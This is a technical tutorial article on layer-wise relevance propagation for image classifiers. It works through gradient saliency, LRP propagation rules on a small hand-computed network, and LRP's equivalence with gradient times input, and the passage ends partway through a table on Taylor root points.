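# Layer-wise relevance propagation: explaining image classifications with heatmaps

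## What a heatmap of a prediction shows

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains the output of an image classifier, a program that scores a photograph for each kind of object it might contain. LRP starts from the score of one class, such as "scooter", and passes it backward through the classifier until every pixel has a share. That share is the pixel's relevance, which is positive if the pixel counted towards "scooter" and negative if it counted against. Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap the same size as the photograph. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method so that human experts could check a classifier's decisions, since a bare yes or no doesn't show them where in the image the evidence lies.

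### How a network computes a score

Most image classifiers of the last decade are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. In the input layer the numbers are the pixel values themselves, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Every later neuron multiplies the activations it receives from the layer before by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. In the notation of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the activation of neuron $j$ is

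$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

In image networks, $\sigma$ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the activations 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −1.5 and a bias of 0.2. The sum is −0.3, so the neuron's activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum becomes 1.2, and so does the neuron's activation.

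In an image network's convolutional layers, each neuron connects only to a small window of the previous layer. Each layer uses the same weights at every window position, so it acts as a set of small filters sliding over its input. Max-pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest activation in each window. Layers near the end of the network are fully connected, which means each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

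The last of these layers has one neuron per class. Its raw output is the logit, the score $S_c$ of class $c$. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

Explanation methods usually start from a class's logit rather than its probability, since the probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used logits to generate images that typify a class. With two classes at logits 5 and 3, the leading class has a probability of about 0.88. If the other logit falls to 1, that probability rises to about 0.98, although the leading class's logit is still 5.

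All of this is the forward pass. Networks also have a backward pass, which computes gradients. A gradient is a list of partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which the output changes with one number inside the network. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *Caffe*. Each layer takes the gradient with respect to its outputs, uses it to compute the gradients with respect to its weights and its inputs, and passes the gradient for its inputs to the layer below. A ReLU lets the gradient through if its input sum was positive and blocks it otherwise. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient to the neuron that had the largest activation. Training uses the gradients for the weights to adjust them in small steps and reduce the network's errors. To explain a finished network, one leaves the weights unchanged and carries the gradient down to the pixels.

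### ImageNet, CaffeNet and VGG-16

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, more than 14 million of them by August 2014. The relevant part here is the data for its annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the classification task, which uses photographs from Flickr and other search engines and 1,000 object categories, none of which contains another. Each photograph has one correct label, even if it shows other objects too. The 2012 edition has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

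CaffeNet is one of the trained networks that anyone could download with Caffe, the Berkeley software that Jia and colleagues present. BAIR, the research group that distributes Caffe, describes CaffeNet as AlexNet with a minor variation, trained on the 2012 data. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. CaffeNet takes images of 227 × 227 pixels. According to OpenVINO's *caffenet* page, it ranks the correct label first for 56.7% of images and among its top five for 79.9%.

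Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16, a deeper network, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, all with ReLUs except at the output, and every convolutional filter covers a 3 × 3 window. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 window as one large filter, with fewer weights and more ReLU steps. The network has 138 million parameters and performs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 × 224 pixels, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading through all those operations. Far more accurate classifiers exist now, but much of the evidence about LRP comes from these two networks.

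### The gradient saliency map

The simplest heatmap comes straight from the backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. For a small neighbourhood around the given image, they reasoned, the network behaves almost like a linear function, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. A pixel with a large partial derivative is one that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. Since a colour pixel has three partial derivatives, the map needs a way to merge them into one value, and the general formula takes a norm over the colour channels:

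$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\|_q$$

Here $f$ is the logit and $x_{p,c}$ is the value of pixel $p$ in colour channel $c$. Simonyan and colleagues used $q = \infty$, which gives the largest of the three magnitudes. The other common choice, $q = 2$, gives the square root of the sum of their squares. For partial derivatives of 0.3, −0.4 and 0, the pixel's saliency is 0.4 with $q = \infty$ and 0.5 with $q = 2$. Both choices discard the sign, so the saliency doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

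Such a map takes one backward pass to compute and carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to seed a colour-based segmentation and entered the resulting bounding boxes in the 2013 ILSVRC localisation contest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without bounding boxes.

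### Sensitivity and contribution

A heatmap can locate the object without accounting for the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this difference with a car detector. Gradients help answer "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a person looking at a prediction usually wants to know "what makes this image a car?" Their gradient map squares each partial derivative, so its values add up to the squared length of the gradient. That total measures how steeply the score changes with small changes to the image and has no fixed relation to the score itself.

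*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. The gradient map assigns high values to bare stretches of road because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score. These values correctly show the score's sensitivity to changes in the road, but the bare road in the photograph is hardly a reason for the score the network gave.

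The difference between sensitivity and contribution can be stated exactly for a linear classifier. Ignoring the bias for now, its score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The partial derivative for input $i$ is $w_i$, so sensitivity is $w_i^2$ or $|w_i|$, depending on the variant. The contribution of input $i$ is the term it adds to the sum, $w_i x_i$. As an example, we can apply an invented classifier for urban scenes to two images. Its three inputs measure how much of an image consists of buildings, cars and trees.

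| Input | Weight | Sensitivity (weight squared) | Image A: amount | Image A: contribution | Image B: amount | Image B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Trees | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | | 14 | | 3 | | 1 |

Cars have the highest sensitivity in both images, even though image A contains no cars. The sensitivities are the same for every image, and their sum of 14 matches neither score. The contributions differ from image to image and add up to the score each time. Trees contribute negatively, as they should for a classifier that treats them as a sign of countryside.

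A decomposition can add up to the score and still not be sensible. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. For image A, this gives 2.4 for buildings, 0 for cars and 0.6 for trees. The total is still 3, but trees now appear as evidence for a city. Bach and colleagues therefore also ask that the sign of a relevance match the direction of the evidence. The bias belongs to no input, so a decomposition also needs a rule for distributing it. In their linear example, they spread it evenly over all the inputs.

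The product $w_i x_i$ also assumes that an input of zero means nothing is there. That holds for amounts of trees, but less obviously for pixels, where zero may stand for black or, after the usual subtraction of the average colour, for a shade of grey. The encoding can therefore affect the heatmap a good deal. When Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, they rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that blank paper could count as evidence as well as ink.

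### The origin of LRP

A deep network is not a weighted sum of its pixels, so there are no terms to read off. The paper by Bach and colleagues, which appeared in PLOS ONE on 10 July 2015, set out to recover a comparable sum anyway. Their objection to gradients was that the slope at an image has no direct relationship to the score there. The slope may even point towards a nearby peak of the function, when the thing to explain is the distance from zero, the value at which their classifiers were undecided. (For a network that ranks 1,000 classes against each other, zero is not obviously the undecided value, as Samek and colleagues concede.)

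LRP works around the missing sum by handling one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues define it by a set of constraints rather than a single formula. The relevance in each layer must add up to the score being explained, and each neuron must divide the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. They also credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier proposal of the same kind for hierarchical networks. Various propagation rules satisfy the constraints, at least approximately, and they produce visibly different heatmaps.

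The 2015 paper covered both neural networks and bag-of-words classifiers, an older design that matches small patches of an image against a vocabulary of typical patches and classifies the image by the resulting statistics. In both cases the method works on a classifier that has already been trained. Bach and colleagues produced heatmaps for the ready-made ImageNet network from Caffe on a modest CPU, without retraining it.

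To draw the heatmap, one adds the relevances of each pixel's three colour channels, which keeps the sign without needing a norm. Bach and colleagues then divide all values by the largest absolute value in the image and map them to colours, with red for strong positive relevance and blue for negative. Because this division stretches every heatmap to full intensity, an image with very weak evidence for a class can look as vivid as one with very strong evidence. Scaling a whole set of images by one common maximum avoids this.

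### Why a heatmap is not an outline of the object

A heatmap "always represents the classifier's view", as Samek and colleagues put it, so the colour need not fall on the object, although people tend to judge heatmaps by whether it does. They use a handwritten 3 as an example. An outline of the digit would colour every stroke equally, which would not help explain why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9. The LRP heatmap puts relevance on the middle bar and also on the blank paper to the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

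Bach and colleagues tested whether relevance assigned to blank paper is meaningful. Using the threes and fours in their test set, about a thousand of each, they inverted the background pixels with the highest relevance, turning white to black. The score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. The score fell only slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. So the network was using the empty space, and a measure that favored heatmaps confined to the ink would have wrongly penalized this one.

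In photographs, the background can play a similar role. Bach and colleagues mention sky as a clue to aeroplanes and bottles as evidence for a dining table. The heatmap also depends on the quality of the classifier. A network trained without any 3s cannot have learned that the gap on the left is important, and a random classifier produces random heatmaps even with a good explanation method. A heatmap that looks wrong may therefore result from a poor method or a poor classifier, and its appearance alone is not enough to tell which.

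## A small network decomposed by hand

Nobody knows the correct heatmap of a photograph in advance, so LRP is easier to follow first on a network whose every number fits on a page. Take one with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1, \qquad S = h_1 - h_2 = 2.$$

LRP has to divide the score of 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is awkward because $x_1$ raises the score through $h_1$ but also lowers it by raising $h_2$, which the output subtracts.

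### From the score back to the inputs

LRP begins with a forward pass that stores the activation of every neuron. One then picks a class, sets the relevance of its output neuron to its logit, and sets the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. In *Tutorial*, a guide to programming LRP, Montavon (2016) does this for a photograph of a castle. VGG-16 gives the photograph a logit of 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 7.1 for "traffic light". The code keeps the 11.0 and replaces the other 999 scores with zeros. The chosen class need not be the one with the highest logit. Samek and colleagues point out that if the network is wrong, one can start from the correct label to see what evidence the network found for it.

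Next, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Bach and colleagues call the portions messages and write $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the message from neuron $j$ down to its input $i$. The basic rule, LRP-0, makes each message proportional to what the input contributed in the forward pass:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

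A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The same two operations then apply to the next layer down, and so on to the pixels.

In the small network, the output neuron received 3 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$. Dividing its relevance of 2 in that proportion gives

$$R_{h_1} = \tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2 = 3, \qquad R_{h_2} = \tfrac{-1}{2}\cdot 2 = -1.$$

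Neuron $h_1$ received 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 goes down as 1 and 2. Neuron $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which add up to 1. Its relevance of −1 therefore goes down as $\tfrac{2}{1}\cdot(-1) = -2$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1}\cdot(-1) = 1$. Adding the messages at each input gives

$$R_{x_1} = 1 - 2 = -1, \qquad R_{x_2} = 2 + 1 = 3.$$

The positive message from $h_2$ to $x_2$ makes sense because a larger $x_2$ reduces $h_2$, and a smaller $h_2$ raises the score.

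### Why the total stays the same

The two relevances add up to 2, as they should. This follows from a single condition on the messages, that each neuron hands down exactly what it holds: $\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$. LRP-0 meets it in a network without biases because the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one. Summing over a whole layer and then swapping the order of summation gives

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_i R_i.$$

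The layer below therefore has the same total relevance as the layer above. This holds at every step from the output to the pixels, so the pixel relevances add up to the score being explained.

The proof uses only the condition on the messages, not the LRP-0 formula, so any rule that meets the condition counts as LRP under the definition of Bach and colleagues, even a poor one. Suppose every neuron splits its relevance evenly over its inputs. The output passes 1 to each hidden neuron, each hidden neuron passes 0.5 to each input, and the result is (1, 1). The total is right, but the split ignores every weight in the network. Bach and colleagues also suggest an ordering constraint. When a neuron's relevance and input sum are both positive, the larger of two positive contributions must not get the smaller message. An even split also satisfies this constraint.

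### Adding a constant, or favouring positive weights

LRP-0 runs into trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 2 and −1.99, the sum is 0.01, and the two inputs get 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. LRP-ε limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

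where the sign counts as +1 when $z_j = 0$. The fractions no longer add up to one, so some relevance disappears at every neuron.

Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in the example turns the output's denominator from 2 into 3. The hidden neurons get $\tfrac{3}{3}\cdot 2 = 2$ and $\tfrac{-1}{3}\cdot 2 = -0.67$. The denominator of $h_1$ becomes 4, so it passes down 0.5 and 1. The denominator of $h_2$ becomes 2, so it passes down −0.67 and 0.33. The inputs end with

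$$R_{x_1} = 0.5 - 0.67 = -0.17, \qquad R_{x_2} = 1 + 0.33 = 1.33.$$

They add up to 1.17, and the constant ε has absorbed the missing 0.83. Neuron $h_1$, whose inputs contribute with the same sign, passes on three quarters of its relevance, while $h_2$, whose inputs contribute with opposite signs, passes on half. According to Samek and colleagues, the rule is meant to damp neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory. An ε of 1 is very large for sums between 1 and 3. In Montavon's code, ε is a tenth of the typical size of a layer's sums for a small digit network and a quarter of it for VGG-16.

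LRP-γ instead changes the weights before the division. It adds to each positive weight γ times that weight and leaves the negative ones alone:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j, \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w).$$

The sum includes the bias, as the weight of a constant input of 1. With $\gamma = 1$ every positive weight doubles. The contributions to the output become 6 and −1, so $h_1$ gets $\tfrac{6}{5}\cdot 2 = 2.4$ and $h_2$ gets $\tfrac{-1}{5}\cdot 2 = -0.4$. Neuron $h_1$ divides its 2.4 into 0.8 and 1.6, as before in the ratio of one to two. The contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1, so it passes down $\tfrac{4}{3}\cdot(-0.4) = -0.53$ and $\tfrac{-1}{3}\cdot(-0.4) = 0.13$. This time

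$$R_{x_1} = 0.8 - 0.53 = 0.27, \qquad R_{x_2} = 1.6 + 0.13 = 1.73.$$

The total is 2 again, but the relevance of $x_1$ has changed sign. In this network the change happens at $\gamma = 0.5$.

### Dividing positive and negative contributions separately

LRP-αβ keeps the two kinds of contribution apart. Write $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for their sums over all inputs, including the bias. Then

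$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Inputs that pushed the neuron up share α times its relevance, and inputs that pushed it down share −β times its relevance. Neither denominator mixes signs, so positive and negative terms can't nearly cancel and make the fractions very large. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their β has the opposite sign to the one used here. Their example sets both α and β to one half, which in the small network would give $h_2$ a relevance of +1, although the output subtracts $h_2$.

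With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the output gives $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ to $h_1$ and $-1 \cdot 2 = -2$ to $h_2$. Neuron $h_2$ has one input of each sign, and it passes $2\cdot(-2) = -4$ to $x_1$ and $-1\cdot(-2) = 2$ to $x_2$. Both contributions to $h_1$ are positive, so $z^-$ is zero and the second fraction in the formula is 0/0, which is undefined. If a program treats this fraction as zero, $h_1$ passes on 8 units of relevance although it received only 4. The inputs then receive (−1.33, 7.33), which adds up to 6 although the output score is 2. The rule conserves relevance only where the positive and negative sums are both nonzero.

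A simple fix is to use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ at any neuron without negative contributions. Then $h_1$ passes down 1.33 and 2.67, and the inputs get (−2.67, 4.67), which adds up to 2. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) lets α and β vary from neuron to neuron throughout the network, for instance with a larger α at more active neurons.

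With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ everywhere, the rule becomes the z+ rule, for which there is also a derivation from the behaviour of a single neuron:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\, R_j.$$

Under the z+ rule, $h_1$ receives the whole score of 2 and $h_2$ receives nothing. Neuron $h_1$ then passes $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 = 0.67$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 = 1.33$ to the inputs. A positive score cannot produce negative relevance under this rule, so the result omits the negative contribution that $x_1$ makes through $h_2$. Samek and colleagues note that LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. In this example, $\gamma = 100$ already gives (0.66, 1.34).

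| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, repaired at $h_1$ | 4 | −2 | −2.67 | 4.67 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The rules disagree about whether $x_1$ is evidence for or against the class, and the network's behaviour doesn't settle it. A slight increase in $x_1$ lowers the score, which suggests that $x_1$ is evidence against the class. But setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the score at exactly 2, because $h_1$ falls to 2 and $h_2$ switches off. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages what an input adds to the score over every order in which one can switch the inputs on from zero. Switching on $x_1$ first changes the score from 0 to −1, while switching it on after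 $x_2$ changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.5, and that of $x_2$ is 2.5.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that raising γ above zero, especially in lower layers, brings LRP closer to Shapley values in practice. In the small network, a γ of 0.25, the value in Montavon's code for the lower part of VGG-16, gives $x_1$ a relevance of −0.30, which is closer to its Shapley value of −0.5 than the −1 of LRP-0. But a γ of 1 gives 0.27, which is farther away than −1. Experiments on photographs are needed to determine which rule suits which part of a real network.

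Gibaru and Nyiri later connected the LRP rules by finding an optimisation problem that the rules solve, although Bach and colleagues had stressed that LRP was not the solution of one. Gibaru and Nyiri start from reference proportions for every neuron and use relative entropy, which measures how far one set of proportions departs from another. Each LRP rule is then the only flow that conserves relevance and has zero relative entropy to its reference. LRP-0 uses the signed contributions themselves as the reference, and other references give z+ and LRP-αβ. Someone still has to choose the reference, and that choice determines the rule.

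### Biases, max-pooling and the softmax

Real networks have biases, and a bias takes a share of the relevance. Give $h_1$ a bias of 1. Its activation rises to 4, the score to 3 and, under LRP-0, its relevance to 4. The bias belongs in the denominator, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 1$ from $h_1$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot 4 = 2$, the same as before. The inputs still have −1 and 3, and the remaining unit of the score stays with the bias. In general, Bach and colleagues show, the inputs of neuron $j$ receive

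$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

A negative bias at an active neuron makes the bracket larger than one, so the inputs receive more than the neuron held.

Redistributing the bias's share makes the pixels account for the full score. Spreading it evenly over the inputs of $h_1$ gives (−0.5, 3.5). Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives (−0.67, 3.67), since $h_1$ then divides all 4 units in a 1:2 ratio. Both results add up to 3. Gibaru and Nyiri instead keep the biases as separate nodes, and their conservation identities then hold on VGG-16 up to rounding error. The share of the score that ends up in those nodes depends on the propagation rule.

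A max-pooling layer has no weights. The usual treatment, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adopts, sends all the relevance to the neuron with the highest activation in the window. Bach and colleagues derive the same treatment as the limit of a family of averages that put increasing emphasis on the largest value. Montavon's code instead treats the layer as average pooling in the backward pass. For a window with activations 3, 1, 0 and 0 and a relevance of 2, the usual treatment gives all the relevance to the first neuron, while averaging with LRP-0 gives 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. Samek and colleagues handle batch normalisation, which rescales activations, by folding the rescaling into the weights of a neighbouring layer before running LRP.

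LRP starts from the logit rather than the softmax output, which is influenced by competing classes and can saturate. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) illustrate saturation with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A single input of 100 raises the output from 0.5 to about 1 and gets credit for 0.5. Two inputs of 100 also raise it to about 1, so each gets credit for only 0.25. Measured before the sigmoid, each input contributes 100 in both cases.

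Using the logit also has a weakness, because an input that raises the logits of all classes equally receives relevance for every class even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues remove this shared evidence by taking each weight into a class's logit and subtracting the average of the corresponding weights over all classes, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### LRP-0 as gradient times input

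Bach and colleagues wrote that LRP differs from methods based on partial derivatives because its formulas don't need differentiable neurons. Less than a year later, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP-0 in a ReLU network gives the same numbers as gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's partial derivative by the pixel's value.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, give a short proof by induction. The claim is that in every layer

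$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}.$$

At the explained output neuron this is true, since its relevance is its own value and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for the neurons $j$ of some layer. For the layer below, LRP-0 gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

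An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel. An inactive one has $a_j = 0$ and no relevance to hand down, and the gradient doesn't pass through it either. What remains is a sum over the active neurons,

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = a_i\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. So the claim holds one layer further down, and hence at the pixels. Max-pooling doesn't disturb the argument as long as all relevance goes to the largest neuron, because the gradient takes the same route. Nor do biases, provided they stay in the denominator.

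The example confirms it. With both hidden neurons active, the score is

$$S = (x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = -x_1 + 1.5x_2.$$

The gradient is (−1, 1.5), and multiplying it by the inputs 1 and 2 gives (−1, 3), the LRP-0 result. The cancellation also makes near-zero denominators harmless in exact arithmetic. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing gradient × input directly to avoid them.

So the early claim doesn't hold for LRP-0 in ReLU networks. The formula contains no derivative, but its output equals the gradient multiplied by the input, and *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) counts the rule among the gradient methods. The multiplication still matters, because a plain gradient saliency map of the example would show 1 and 1.5, which don't add up to the score.

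The equivalence also means that LRP-0 has the same faults as the gradient. If $x_2$ stays at 2 and $x_1$ drops to 0.51, the score is 2.49 and LRP-0 gives (−0.51, 3). At $x_1 = 0.49$ the score is still 2.49, but $h_2$ has switched off and LRP-0 gives (0.49, 2). The z+ rule gives about (0.5, 2) in both cases. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input. The LRP-0 heatmaps changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

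Multiplying by the input can also make heatmaps sensitive to noise. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and added increasing noise to the images. Without noise, the LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero and so could receive no relevance. The heatmaps deteriorated as the noise grew, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. This was a comparison by eye on one small network, but background pixels can receive relevance in any image where they aren't zero.

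In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version of this equivalence. For any activation function $f$, LRP with a negligible ε equals the input times a modified gradient in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$ at each neuron. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are identical. For the hyperbolic tangent they differ. At $z = 2$ the slope is 0.07, while the ratio is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. For a sigmoid the ratio grows without bound near zero, since the function equals 0.5 there. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids, with the relevance concentrated on a few pixels. Bach and colleagues had justified their formulas for functions that pass through zero, which the sigmoid does not.

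The equivalence also fails when ε is large enough to change the result noticeably, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out. In the example, an ε of 1 changed (−1, 3) to (−0.17, 1.33). Some newer architectures break the equivalence too. Gibaru and Nyiri report that LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative.

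The other rules remain relatives of the gradient all the same. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write each relevance under LRP-γ as an activation times a factor, $R_i = a_i c_i$, and find that the factors obey

$$c_i = \sum_j (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)\, \frac{\max(0, z_j)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, c_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary chain rule, and the fraction is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. With $\gamma = 1$ the fraction is $\tfrac{3}{6}$ for $h_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for $h_2$. A neuron with conflicting inputs gets a smaller fraction, which falls gradually to 0 as the neuron approaches switching off, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at a threshold. Samek and colleagues call this a smooth variant of the chain rule.

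### Cost and implementation

Since LRP has the same structure as a backward pass, it takes about as much computation as one. Samek and colleagues timed it on a graphics processor and got 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, including the forward pass. This took about three times as long as a forward pass alone. Occlusion, which covers the image one patch at a time and records the drop in the score, produced 2.4 explanations per second. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank or random image to the real one, produced 5.8, with 25 evaluations of the network per image. The comparison doesn't include a single plain gradient, which also needs only one backward pass.

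Montavon's code implements LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ with the same four lines per layer. Let $\rho(w)$ be the weight after any change the rule makes to it.

1. Run the layer forward with the changed weights: $z_j = \varepsilon + \sum_i a_i\,\rho(w_{ij})$.
2. Divide the relevance by the result: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
3. Carry the quotients back through the weights: $c_i = \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\, s_j$.
4. Multiply by the activations: $R_i = a_i c_i$.

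For the hidden layer of the example with $\gamma = 1$, the first line gives 6 and 3. The second gives $2.4/6 = 0.4$ and $-0.4/3 = -0.133$. The third gives $2 \cdot 0.4 - 4 \cdot 0.133 = 0.27$ for $x_1$ and $2 \cdot 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.133 = 0.87$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 0.27 and 1.73, as before.

In a convolutional layer, writing out the third line by hand would be tedious. Montavon's code instead treats the quotients $s_j$ as constants and has the software compute the gradient of $\sum_j z_j s_j$ with respect to the activations, which equals $c_i$. For LRP-ε, Ancona and colleagues replace the derivative of the activation function in TensorFlow, a software library, with the ratio of the function's output to its input. The result of an ordinary gradient call, multiplied by the image, then gives the relevances.

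Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *HiLRP*, which adapts LRP to a range of recent image classifiers. They start from the logit, require every layer to conserve it, and run the propagation on a gradient × input backend with automatic differentiation.

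## The justification from a single neuron

Many propagation rules satisfy conservation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), written by five of the original LRP paper's six authors, conceded that the choice of rule had been "mainly heuristic". It instead derived rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus. For hidden layers, the derivation leads to the z+ rule.

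### Why one expansion of the whole network fails

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at some reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

If the score is zero at $\tilde{x}$, then $\tilde{x}$ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum add up to the score, apart from the approximation error. Each term can then serve as the relevance of its pixel. For a photograph of a building, Montavon and colleagues imagine the ideal root point as the same photograph with only the building blurred.

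Most root points are nothing like that. The small network of the previous section has a score of 2 at the input (1, 2), and around that input the score equals $-x_1 + 1.5x_2$. This expression is zero along a whole line, and every point on the line near enough to share these slopes gives a different answer:

| Root point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 3 |
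| (1, 0.67) | 0 | 2 |
| (1.62, 1.08), the nearest | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 0 |

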